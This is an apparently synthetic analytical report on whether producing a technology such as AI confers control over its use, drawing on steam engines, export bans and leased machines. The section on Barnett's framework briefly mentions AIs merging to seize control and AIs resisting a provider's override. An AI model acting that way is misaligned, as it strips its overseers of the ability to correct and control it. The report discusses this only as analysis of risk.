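# Does control over producing a technology confer control over how it is used?

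## Production, provision and use, and the argument that they can be separated

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam engines, electric power and semiconductors are the usual examples. In *Consumer Protection for General Purpose Technologies* (2026), the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb expects artificial intelligence to be the next. He attributes the outsized effect of such technologies on productivity to the industries that apply them. Firms in those industries invent new products and ways of working based on the technology, and their inventions in turn spur the industry that makes it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likewise classes AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects accounts that treat it as more like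 a new species.

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems. The history of comparable technologies suggests that control over production need not bring control over use. Few firms built steam engines or ran power stations, but the owners of mills, factories and homes chose what to do with the power. If AI follows that pattern, the companies that train it, or the two governments with authority over them, will not necessarily decide what it does for everyone else. Whether it does matters for competition policy, export controls, and the fear that a small group, or an AI system itself, could come to command most of the world's AI.

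### Producer, provider and user

The producer makes the technology. The provider supplies it to users and keeps it running. The user, who may be a person, a firm or a state, decides which tasks to use it for.

For AI, the producer is the developer that trains a model. Training is the computation that produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Running the trained model to do a task is a separate computation, called inference. Both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between a trained model, which developers make from compute, data and algorithms, and a deployed model, which combines the trained model with the compute that runs it.

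Suppose a developer licenses a model to a cloud company, and a hospital pays the cloud company for access so that it can summarise patients' records. The developer is the producer, the cloud company is the provider and the hospital is the user. If the hospital buys access directly from the developer, the developer is both producer and provider. In both cases the model is hosted, meaning that the hospital uses it over a network and never holds the weights. If the model is open-weight (the developer has published the weights), the hospital can run it on its own servers and become its own provider.

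Companies often split these roles between them. Jonathan M. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, finds that partnerships between technology platforms and independent model developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which the platforms specialise in capital and computing infrastructure and the developers in models and applications. A company's role also depends on which technology is being considered. A model developer is a user of chips, and by Akimitsu's figures one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation for AI.

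Economists usually measure how concentrated each role is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the participants' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A single supplier scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu puts the index at about 490 for the organisations that developed frontier models in 2025, about 1,150 for the use of models in July 2026, and 1,410 for cloud infrastructure. Those scores correspond to roughly twenty, nine and seven equal firms. Grouping the developers by country instead of by firm gives a much higher index, about 5,539 for the first part of 2026, which is close to the score for two equal countries. It was 2,977 in 2023.

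The low firm-level scores need careful interpretation. The developer index for 2025 covers 164 models, too many for all of them to have been among the most capable at one time, and counts each release equally regardless of quality. It is therefore compatible with a very small group of developers producing the most capable models. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that routes customers' requests to models from many suppliers, and Akimitsu warns that it is not a census. The country score is harder to discount because Chinese and American organisations together released 147 of the 164 models.

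### Four powers over use

Control over use means any of four powers: to exclude users, to restrict purposes, to observe use, and to direct use. A provider excludes a user by refusing or ending supply. It restricts purposes when it supplies the user but forbids some tasks or builds the product not to perform them. It observes use when it can see what the user is doing. Directing use means deciding which tasks the technology carries out, either by giving the instructions or by getting users to act in ways they would not have chosen.

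The provider of a hosted model has some control over how it is used. It can close accounts, ban certain purposes in its terms of service, train the model to refuse certain requests, scan the traffic on its servers, and change how the model behaves. A developer that has published a model's weights has given up most of this control.

These powers depend on one another to different degrees. A contractual ban is effective only to the extent that the provider is likely to notice a breach and ready to act on it, so it depends on the powers to observe and to exclude. A technical block does not need the threat of exclusion, because it prevents the user from completing the forbidden task. Excluding and observing have counterparts in research on international economic power. Akimitsu takes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the distinction between a "chokepoint effect",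 by which a state denies its adversaries access to a network it controls, and a "panopticon effect", by which it gathers information from what flows through the network.

Critics of the large technology companies often have in mind a broader kind of influence than the four powers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that control over compute, cloud services, data, models and distribution lets a few companies shape the "material and institutional conditions" in which people use AI. On this view, a company can greatly influence use without ever closing an account, because it determines which options people have. That influence is real, but it is diffuse and hard to test against cases. For each of the four powers, one can ask whether a given producer had it and whether it worked.

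Who holds these powers also affects who is responsible for harm. Companies that supply generative AI sometimes respond to complaints by arguing that it is a general-purpose technology, so responsibility lies with the user. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder (2024) find this defence puzzling because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should cancel out the harmful ones. They set out six factors that determine when the defence is persuasive. Both the defence and the claim that users are in control treat use as separate from provision. It is harder for a provider to disclaim responsibility for a harmful use if it can detect and stop that use.

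### Three kinds of concentration

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, is the clearest recent statement of the argument that production, provision and use can be separated in AI. It responds to the researcher Richard Ngo, who had proposed thinking of AI takeoff, the expected period of very rapid progress, as lying somewhere between concentrated (one organisation in one country) and distributed (many organisations and countries). Barnett thought it was important to ask where takeoff would fall in that range, but found the word "concentrated" too vague to answer the question.

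He separated three meanings of concentration in AI. Development is concentrated if a handful of companies or governments produce most of the leading models, which could be measured by their share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. The provision of AI services could still be spread out, because developers might license their models to many companies that each host them for the public. Control over AI services depends on who sets the systems' tasks. At one extreme, every major system obeys one person, such as the US president. At the other, billions of users each decide what the systems they rent will do, or billions of AI agents pursue their own aims.

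In late 2024, Barnett judged that AI development was becoming concentrated, that there was "moderately strong evidence" that provision was consolidating too, and that control looked more diffuse. His main concern was the risk from AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones. A common worry is that the world's powerful AIs could in effect merge into one agent and seize control. He argued that this worry presupposes concentrated control, and is much weaker if a few firms train and host the models but very many users still set them different tasks and adjust them to different goals.

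Barnett's definition of control covers only one of the four powers, the power to direct. Under this definition, a user who types the instructions is in control even if the provider can read them, has prohibited some of them, and could end the service tomorrow. That may be the right definition for his purpose, which concerns the risk of a single unified agent. But it leaves out most of what a producer might do, which matters for whether producers have power over use.

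### The argument in five premises

In the comments Barnett described his framework as mostly an attempt at careful distinctions, not a forecast. To get from there to the conclusion that concentrated production need not bring control over use, one needs roughly these premises:

1. Production, provision and use can each be concentrated to a different degree.
2. A producer cannot use all its output itself, and lives from its customers.
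3. Customers can find substitutes.
4. Contract and law bind the provider.
5. In earlier general-purpose technologies, use spread although production was concentrated.

Barnett makes the points about degree, customers and law in his post and his replies to comments, and he implies the one about substitutes. Other writers make the appeal to history.

It is hard to dispute that production, provision and use can be concentrated to different degrees, and Akimitsu's scores confirm it for AI. By itself, this shows only that producing a technology does not logically entail controlling its use. The remaining premises have to show how often the two go together in practice.

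A firm with far more capacity than it can use itself depends on customers as long as selling access earns more than keeping it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* doubts that this will last, and suggests that the leading AI companies may do better to sell products built with their best models than to sell the models. They would then be doing work that their customers do now, and would need those customers less.

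The argument depends most on substitutes, meaning the best alternative a user can turn to if refused, judged by its quality and how long it takes to obtain. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study how states use trade and finance to coerce others, and their account of threats to withhold supply also fits companies. Such a threat works only if the target would be better off giving in than going without, so the input must matter a good deal and other sources must be hard to find. They also find that a supplier's power falls quickly once an alternative exists. A supplier with 95 percent of an input can dictate terms, but at 85 percent it loses much of its leverage because its customers can buy elsewhere. A medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative provider has a tenth of the market. Russia,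 for example, developed its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after 2014, and they think it suffered less from the financial sanctions of 2022 as a result.

This supports the separation argument, since it implies that a producer's refusals have little effect unless it has a near-monopoly. Some substitution already seems to be happening in AI. The Information's *Ranking AI Labs on Safety, AT&T's Open-Source Pivot* (2026) reported in August that AT&T was using open-source models to hold down what it paid Anthropic and OpenAI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which uses downloads as a proxy for adoption, finds that power over open models has spread to community developers, unaffiliated users and, more recently, Chinese companies. It also raises the possibility that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen are leading a new consolidation, in which case customers who switch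 to open models may again depend on a small group of producers.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that policy should consider whether the people affected can in practice change providers, negotiate terms or get a decision reviewed, not just whether a competing product exists. A competing product may be of little use to a worker whose employer has chosen the system, or to a public body that has built its records around one supplier. AT&T is about the easiest example to pick of a customer that can switch, because it has its own engineers and a large budget.

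Barnett draws a legal comparison with a bank, which hosts its customers' accounts but cannot simply decide how they spend their money. He suggested that contracts and law could set similar limits on AI providers in the future. Economists have since made proposals of this kind. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports a call for rules that would stop providers from deciding arbitrarily who gets access to the technology, along with a warning that AI monopolies might capture the regulators. People who call for such rules evidently think the existing ones are insufficient. Contracts can also restrict customers as well as protect them, because the contract that obliges a provider to serve a customer usually also lists prohibited uses, as the dispute between Anthropic and the US military over permitted uses of its Claude models showed.

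Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, argues for the historical premise in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* (2026). He finds the same sequence in steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the railways. Early firms mistake control of the technology for control of the economy, investment surges, a crash follows, and most of the value goes to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to use the technology. He cites estimates that American railways in 1890 had a private return of 3.5 percent a year and a social return of 48 percent. Sears, a mail-order retailer that relied on railways others had paid for, grew from $750,000 in sales in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Catalini expects open-weight models to play a similar part in AI, giving customers an "escape hatch" if developers move into their line of business.

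Most of this evidence concerns who got rich, which is related to who had control but is a different question. A producer that earns a poor return may still be able to refuse a customer or forbid a purpose, while a very profitable one may not know what its customers are doing. The railway figures show that investors failed to keep the gains from railways, but not whether a farmer could ship grain on a line whose owner wanted to stop him. The history has to be reread with the four powers in mind before it can support the conclusion.

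### The cut-off objection

The most direct challenge to Barnett came from a reader who commented on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* that the three dimensions form a chain of dependency. If development or provision is concentrated, those who hold it can cut off everyone else during takeoff, and the reader expected that they would. If both are diffuse, the reader argued, control must be diffuse too. The reader asked how anyone could control AI without access to the hardware and software, and what would stop someone who has that access.

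Barnett answered that people can gain control over a technology by renting it. Someone who rents a server from Amazon decides what software runs on it. Amazon has the final say in a dispute, but it depends on revenue from customers and could not feasibly put all its servers to private use, so it rents them to the public and gives users wide discretion. In future, the law might protect customers more strongly, as it does with bank accounts, so that a company hosting an AI could not override them without facing enormous consequences. He added that the AIs themselves might resist such an override.

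Barnett also conceded that control might look decentralised when it is not. Governments may have had it all along, since they could pass a law to nationalise AI. If a company such as OpenAI could seize all the AIs it hosts without losing enough customers to hurt its business, then observers who thought control was decentralised would have been wrong about the facts. He regarded that as an error in applying the framework, not a flaw in it.

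That is a fair defence of the distinctions, but it does not refute the reader's point as a claim about the world. Both sides accept that the provider can cut users off, but they disagree about what it would cost. Barnett describes the cost of losing customers in bulk, which strongly deters a provider from turning on all of them. The deterrent is much weaker when a provider drops a single customer, or forbids a single purpose that few customers care about. The lost revenue may then be trivial, and the main deterrent is the alarm that others feel when they hear of it. The reader is also writing about what happens "during takeoff", when a company whose models were improving fast enough might come to value its own use of them above anything customers would pay. In that case, the comparison with Amazon's servers would no longer hold.

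The objection's other claim, that diffuse development and provision guarantee diffuse control, looks too strong. If twenty competing developers are in one country, its government can subject them all to the same order. Akimitsu's scores, which are low by firm and high by country, reflect something close to that situation.

### A yardstick for the cases

Whether a cut-off threat gives a provider control depends on a few quantities. The yardstick below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

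A user gets value V from the uses a provider permits, and would get value s from the best substitute. A forbidden use would give the user additional value u. If the user does this, the provider detects it with probability p and then cuts the user off.

A user who obeys gets V. A user who disobeys gets u in any case, since the task is done by the time the provider notices, but with probability p loses V and has to make do with s. On average disobedience is worth V + u − p(V − s). The user therefore obeys if

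u < p(V − s).

Now suppose the provider can block the forbidden use outright. Cheating is no longer possible, and the user can either stay and get V, or leave for the substitute. If the substitute allows the forbidden use, leaving is worth s + u. The user stays if

u < V − s.

If V = 100, s = 80 and p = 0.5, the provider's service is worth 20 more than the substitute. The user will then obey a rule against a use worth less than 10, and tolerate a block on a use worth less than 20. If the forbidden use is worth 15, the user will break a rule against it but will not leave over a block. If the substitute improves to 95, the thresholds fall to 2.5 and 5, so an improvement of less than a fifth in the substitute removes three quarters of the provider's power.

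| Value of substitute (s) | Chance of detection (p) | User obeys a rule if u is below | User accepts a block if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If p = 0, the rule has no force, however good the provider's service is, because the user risks nothing by ignoring it. A block can still work if it functions without anyone watching. A developer that has handed over the weights may have neither an effective rule nor an effective block, since the user can run the model where the developer can't see it and try to remove any limits built into it.

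The value of s should also account for delay. If a substitute worth 80 a year takes three months to set up, and the user has nothing in the meantime, it yields only 60 in the first year, and the thresholds at p = 0.5 rise to 20 and 40. A user who could comfortably replace a provider in the long run may still give in to the provider in an emergency.

The condition for a block also assumed that the substitute allows the forbidden use. If every alternative also forbids and blocks that use, the user gains nothing by switching and stays as long as V is greater than s. A government that imposes the same limit on all providers can therefore have control over use that no provider has alone.

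*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, models state power with a similar measure. Under its "participation constraint", a target complies with a dominant country's demands only while compliance costs it less than it would lose by refusing. The country's power over the target is the largest cost the target will bear. On this reading, the gap V − s also limits the power to direct, since a user who would lose 20 by being cut off will not follow an instruction that costs more than 20. Threats in the model are also stronger when combined. If the provider in the example also ran the user's data storage, with a gap of 30 between that service and its nearest rival, and threatened to withdraw both at once, the user would stand to lose 50.

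All of this assumes that the provider would carry out its threat. The threat is credible only if the provider can bear the lost revenue and any retaliation, such as a lawsuit, a government's displeasure or the departure of other customers. Clayton and colleagues show that even a successful threat leads those who feel exposed to start building alternatives. In the yardstick's terms, using the power raises s. They conclude that a dominant supplier can gain by credibly committing to limit its demands.

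Catalini describes how the Pennsylvania Railroad tried to stand up to a customer it depended on. In 1876 the railroad was the largest freight carrier in the world, and John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil accounted for most of its oil traffic. When an affiliate of the railroad expanded into refining, Rockefeller demanded that it withdraw. Tom Scott, who led the railroad, refused. Rockefeller moved his freight to rival lines, and the Pennsylvania fought a price war to attract other shippers, in some cases paying rebates larger than the freight charge itself. The great rail strike of 1877 used up the railroad's remaining funds, and Standard Oil ended up with the affiliate's assets. Later that year the railroad was paying Standard 20 cents a barrel, even on oil it hauled for Standard's competitors. Control over the use of the trains had passed from the company that ran them to one very large user,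 at the expense of smaller ones.

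## The steam engine: a patent monopoly and a ban on machine exports

James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton held a patent monopoly over the most efficient steam engine in Britain until 1800, but they made only a small part of it themselves. Their customers bought most of the parts, hired engineers to assemble them, and ran the engine on their own premises. Because the partners' power came from the patent, their case shows how much control the law can give a producer over how a machine is used once someone else has it.

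### The condenser and the premium

Thomas Newcomen developed the older steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a lot of coal reheating it. Watt's design, which he patented in 1769, kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. As O'Sullivan (2021) recounts in *Power & Profit*, Boulton acquired two-thirds of the patent in 1772 in payment of a debt, and his lobbying helped secure the 1775 Act of Parliament that extended it for another 25 years.

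The copper and tin mines of Cornwall were the partners' first large market. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) describes the usual terms. The mine paid for the engine, and local engineers often built it. Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, directions and a few parts that needed precise workmanship, such as the valves. In return, the mine paid them a premium worth one-third of the coal the engine saved.

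To calculate the saving, both sides needed a figure for the older engines. In the summer of 1778 a committee observed two of them at the Poldice mine, where they burned 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days. From the committee's report, Pole gives them a "duty" of about 7.04 million, meaning that a bushel of coal raised 7.04 million pounds of water by one foot. The engineer John Smeaton had improved Newcomen's design to a duty of about 10 million, and when he tested one of Watt's engines he measured about 18 million. Applying those figures to the pumping done at Poldice gives the coal that each type would have needed:

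| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal for 61 days at Poldice (bushels) |
|---|---|---|
| Older Newcomen type | 7.04 | 14,080 |
| Smeaton's improved type | 10 | 9,909 |
| Watt's | 18 | 5,505 |

Watt's engine burns 8,575 fewer bushels of coal than the older type. The mine pays the partners a premium equal to the value of 2,858 of those bushels and keeps the rest of the saving, so its combined bill for coal and the premium falls by about 41 percent.

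The fee depended heavily on which engine Watt's was compared with. Smeaton's engine was the better substitute, and Watt's saved only 4,404 bushels against it, a third of which is 1,468. By measuring from the older type, the partners nearly doubled their fee and took about two-thirds of what their engine saved over Smeaton's. Watt admitted to Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines". Mine owners later complained, although Pole points out that they had agreed to the standard. He reports that Cornwall was said to have paid the partners nearly £180,000 for coal savings by the time the patent expired.

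### Where the patent had force

Boulton and Watt did not dominate engine building across Britain as a whole. Kanefsky, in *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century*, describes a database of more than 2,500 engines from that century. Counts of Boulton and Watt's engines range from 451 to 478, or fewer than one in five. Their share of new engines after 1775 must have been higher, since the database also covers the decades before they started. But many users still chose a Newcomen engine, which had been free to copy since 1733.

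Watt engines had almost the whole market in Cornwall. By 1783, according to Cornish Mining's *Engines and Steam Technologies*, 21 were at work there and only one Newcomen engine was still running. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because it came from Wales by sea, so an engine that burned less than half as much as a Newcomen engine was worth a great deal to the mines. At a colliery, where coal was cheap, the Newcomen engine was nearly as good. In the yardstick's terms, V − s was large in Cornwall and small on a coalfield, although the same patent applied in both places.

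Even in Cornwall the partners struggled to enforce their terms. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, explains that mine owners came to resent the premium because it was highest in winter, when the mines pumped most and produced least, and because the owners learned what they owed only after they had incurred it. *Engine Dues*, an account of how the partners calculated their charges, adds that the method was too complicated for the mine owners. The partners tried a formula based on cylinder size and stroke length, and eventually fixed an annual sum in each contract.

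According to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, the mine owners also threatened to adopt an engine by the Hornblowers, a rival family of engineers. The threat had little effect because the Hornblowers could not yet get their engine to work satisfactorily. Jonathan Hornblower had developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Boulton and Watt refused to license their patent to him, which held back his attempts to perfect it.

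Some mines then had local engineers build "pirate" engines without a licence, openly challenging the patent. A long legal dispute followed, which the partners won in 1799, a year before the patent expired. For most of the patent's life, a mine that broke the rules faced an uncertain penalty, because the partners had to both find the engine and persuade a court. Their victory also ended whatever goodwill they had left. According to Nuvolari, orders from Cornish mines stopped completely after 1800, and the partners recalled their agent.

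### What the partners could not decide

Of the four powers over use, the patent gave Boulton and Watt a slow and expensive form of exclusion and some ability to observe. Watt devised a counter that recorded an engine's strokes. From the count, the partners could work out how much coal an older engine would have burned, and they also knew how hard a mine was pumping. A buyer who wanted to sell or move an engine also had to notify them, because the premium depended on the local price of coal.

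The counter and the duty to give notice did not limit what a mine could use the engine for. Under the terms that Pole and Nuvolari describe, the mine could choose which seams to drain and how much ore to raise. The partners' income rose with the amount of work an engine did, so they had little reason to limit that work. They did restrict how others could use the invention in new designs, as when they refused to let Smeaton fit separate condensers to existing engines.

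Boulton wanted a say in the copper business, but the patent didn't give him one, so he sought it through the copper market. In 1785, O'Sullivan writes, he joined John Vivian and others in creating the Cornish Metal Company, a cartel meant to control the price of copper. It failed, and Boulton and his associates became involved in efforts to cut the mines' output. In October 1787 some 400 miners, angry that the engines had stopped, gathered and threatened to pull down Vivian's house. Boulton left by the back way when they hinted that they would call on him too.

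The partners did not foresee how valuable driving mills, one of the engine's main uses, would become. In 1782 Watt doubted that mills would be worth their while because he calculated that the premium on one would be at most £20 a year. By 1800 manufacturers were their main market. Catalini points to cotton as where much of steam's value ended up, and cotton goods made up about half of British domestic exports by 1830. This is suggestive, but the patent had expired thirty years earlier, so the export figure cannot show who would have gained if the monopoly had lasted.

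### Cornish engines after 1800, and the dispute over delay

Once the premiums ended, Cornish mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design, operation and duty of each engine. Around the same time Richard Trevithick built an engine that combined a condenser with high-pressure steam. He did not patent it, and he let others copy it.

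Efficiency then rose steadily. Cornish engines had averaged about 17 million in 1798, when two local men measured them because of the patent lawsuit, according to Grace's Guide. Nuvolari quotes Pole's estimate that improvements after 1821 raised the average from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best engines to over 100 million.

Nuvolari attributes this openness partly to how the mines did business. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer get the next one. Bad memories of Boulton and Watt also played a part. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although theirs was the liveliest engineering community in the country.

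Historians and economists disagree about whether Watt's patent had held this progress back. Boldrin and Levine, two economists who oppose patents, argue in Mises Daily that Watt stayed ahead through "superior exploitation of the legal system". Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay* quotes their argument that so many innovations appeared just after the patent expired because rivals had been waiting for it to end. They estimate that this delayed the industrial revolution by a couple of decades. Nuvolari also thinks the patent seriously harmed innovation, though he does not go as far as they do.

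Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents*, accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800. They attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous, and suggest that Watt's patent may even have hastened the engines' development. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

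Scholars disagree about how broad Watt's patent was. Nuvolari reads it as covering every engine with a separate condenser and every engine in which steam itself did the work, which would include all high-pressure engines. According to *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010), Selgin and Turner reply that the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's protection extended only to the condenser.

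The Cornish record only partly supports each side. If the patent had been the only obstacle, efficiency should have improved soon after 1800, yet it took more than ten years. But Trevithick's pumping engine used a condenser, so even on the narrow reading no one could lawfully have built it before 1800 without the partners' permission. The patent probably delayed some designs, though the claim that it delayed the whole industrial revolution by decades looks greatly exaggerated. The two sides disagree about how good and how common steam engines were, and neither claims that Watt had a say in how owners used them.

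### Britain's bans on emigration and exports

Britain tried to keep its new industrial methods from foreigners. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. They covered textiles, metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining, among other trades. A 1749 act made it a crime to entice workers in any British manufacture to go abroad. In Ireland, a 1785 law set a £500 fine and a year in prison for recruiting a textile worker for a foreign employer. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843. Most of the evidence about how the bans worked concerns textile machines, not steam engines.

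Enforcement was poor. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) describes the policy as increasingly "incapable of enforcement" despite the ingenuity of its officials. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about his research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British officials abroad rarely managed to identify offenders, apart from one energetic consul in Philadelphia.

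Emigrants could also lie. In 1817 Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston that American customs officers had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without taking a false oath. The officers laughed and wrote down his reply, a line from the satirist Samuel Butler to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

No one knows how much got out, but some of the most important textile technology did. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery, and he settled in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–1811. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, a Lancashire-born Jacobite working for the French government, recruited English workmen and collected samples of tools for several decades.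 Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French employers sent some of their English workers home to fetch the latest machines and recruit more men.

A smuggled machine was often useless without someone who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine that could spin fine yarn, reached Philadelphia, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. In the 1820s British engineers still disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. The London toolmaker Henry Maudslay thought drawings were enough for the French, while manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow insisted that a full-size machine was necessary. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated his foreign rivals because he was used to working with precision tools he had developed himself.

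The bans therefore probably delayed other countries, especially while the knowledge was mostly in workers' heads, but they gave Britain no power over machines that had already left the country. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many British industrialists opposed the bans, partly because they cost them sales and partly because they encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery. Clayton and colleagues describe the same response in their work on economic coercion.

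### How far the comparison with AI goes

A mine that had a steam engine could run it without Watt, and a skilled mechanic could copy it. Anyone with an AI model's published weights can likewise run the model without its developer, and can copy it far more easily than a mechanic could copy an engine. The developer can attach a licence to the weights, but to enforce it would have to find out about a breach and go to court, as Boulton and Watt had to. A manufacturer of physical machines could keep more control over them by leasing them instead of selling them.

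A state that controls exports today may also be better placed than Britain was. According to the blog post on Jeremy's research, the spinning jenny was a fairly simple machine, while the equipment for making advanced chips has thousands of parts, many of them highly sophisticated and made in third countries. The post also notes that many foreign firms now make a special effort to comply with American restrictions because they fear the penalties.

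The comparison is weakest for hosted models. A mine that quarrelled with Boulton and Watt risked a lawsuit and might have trouble getting its next engine, but its existing engine would keep pumping until a court intervened. A hospital that uses a hosted model loses access as soon as the provider closes its account.

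## Leased machines: United Shoe Machinery and IBM

Boulton and Watt lost most of their control over an engine after a mine received it. But a company that leases its machines still owns them after delivery, so it can set conditions on their use, inspect them and take them back. In the first half of the twentieth century, two American companies built very strong market positions by leasing. United Shoe Machinery Corporation supplied most of the machines in American shoe factories, and International Business Machines (IBM) supplied most of the machines that sorted and counted punched cards.

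### United Shoe Machinery's leases

United began in 1899 as a merger of several makers of shoe machinery. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts put United's market share between 75 and 95 percent, and probably about 85. United offered 342 types of machine, 178 of which it would lease but not sell, including the most complicated ones and those that earned it the most.

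Clayton and colleagues estimate that a supplier with 85 percent of an input has already lost much of its leverage. But United's share varied by type of machine. It had supplied 99 percent of pulling-over machines, which pulled a shoe's upper over the wooden form that gives the shoe its shape, but only 40 percent of the machines that attached soles with cement. A factory that needed a pulling-over machine had almost no other supplier, and because shoemaking is a long series of operations, one missing machine holds up the rest.

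Until 1922 the leases usually ran for 17 years. Under the terms the U.S. Supreme Court described in a decision that year, factories could use some machines only on shoes that had already passed through other United machines. They also had to buy supplies from United, and some had to pay it a royalty on shoes made with competitors' machines. A factory that needed more machines of certain kinds had to get them from United or lose those it had. One lease in the files of the U.S. Department of Justice limited an auxiliary machine to insoles that another leased machine had reinforced.

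If a factory broke one lease, United could cancel all of them, so trying out a single rival machine could put the factory's whole business at risk. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of combined threat. United often chose not to enforce these clauses, and the Court found that United frequently had only to remind a factory of them.

After 1922 United offered its machines on ten-year leases. A factory had to use each machine "to its full capacity" on all the footwear it could process. The District Court found that in practice United objected only if the factory gave the work to a competitor's machine, not if the factory did it by hand or stopped doing it. United also charged more to take back a machine early if a competitor's machine would replace it. For example, if a machine for attaching wooden heels had a minimum charge of $6 a month and five years left on the lease, a factory that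 replaced it with another United machine paid a return charge of $75. Under a plan United adopted in 1935, a factory that switched to a competitor's machine paid another $120, half the minimum charge for eight months of each remaining year.

United could observe its customers closely. Its staff had access to the machines at all times and could fit counters to them, and factories had to keep daily production records if United asked. Staff also wrote reports on the competitors' machines they saw. United held about 76,000 of these reports, covering factories that made more than 95 percent of American shoes.

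Many factories benefited from leasing. They could start up without buying machines, and United repaired the leased ones promptly at no extra charge. Almost no manufacturer who testified expressed dissatisfaction, although the court could not tell whether they were content or afraid to complain. The court also noted that much of this generosity was informal and that United could withdraw it at will, which gave United more control than a seller would have had.

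### IBM's cards

IBM leased three kinds of machine. One punched holes in cards to record data, another sorted the cards, and a third, the tabulator, counted or added up what was on them. Electrical contacts made through the holes controlled the sorter and the tabulator. Justice Stone explained in the Supreme Court's 1936 opinion on IBM's leases that a lease ended if the customer used any card IBM had not made. IBM and its only remaining competitor, Remington Rand, had also agreed not to seek card orders from each other's customers. IBM sold 3 billion cards a year, 81 percent of the total. Over the previous decade, cards had brought in about $3.2 million a year, a third as much as the machines.

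A special lease let the US government make its own cards if it paid 15 percent more rent. At IBM's average receipts, 15 percent of the income from machines was about $1.46 million, or 46 percent of the income from cards. A typical customer on those terms would therefore have saved money only by making cards for less than about 55 percent of IBM's price, the figure Stone gives. The government made its own cards in large quantities. If it did so to save money, IBM was charging nearly double what the cards cost to make.

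### What a maker gains by leasing

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a monopolist selling durable goods competes with its own past sales. Suppose one company makes a machine that lasts two years and costs nothing to make. Fifty factories would each pay up to $100 a year to use one, and another fifty would each pay up to $40.

If the company leases, it earns the most by charging $100 a year. It leases to the first fifty factories and earns $5,000 a year, or $10,000 in total. At $40 it would lease to all hundred factories but earn only $4,000 a year.

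If the company sells its machines, it would like to charge the first fifty factories $200 each for two years' use. But once they have bought, it can make more money in the second year by selling to the other fifty at $40. The first fifty expect this, and each could wait and get the second year's use for $40. That would leave the factory $60 better off than paying $200 now, so none of them will pay more than $140 at the start. The company earns $7,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, $1,000 less than from leasing. Selling to everyone at the start for $80 would bring in only $8,000.

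The problem gets worse if the machine lasts longer or the seller can cut its price more often. In Coase's extreme case, the price immediately falls to the cost of production. A lessor avoids this because if it lowered the rent for new customers, it would also have to lower it for existing customers when their leases came up for renewal, so it has no reason to undercut itself.

Leasing also kept United's machines out of the second-hand market. The District Court found that United therefore did not have to compete with its own used machines, and that rivals could not buy a machine to take it apart, copy its unpatented parts and try out improvements.

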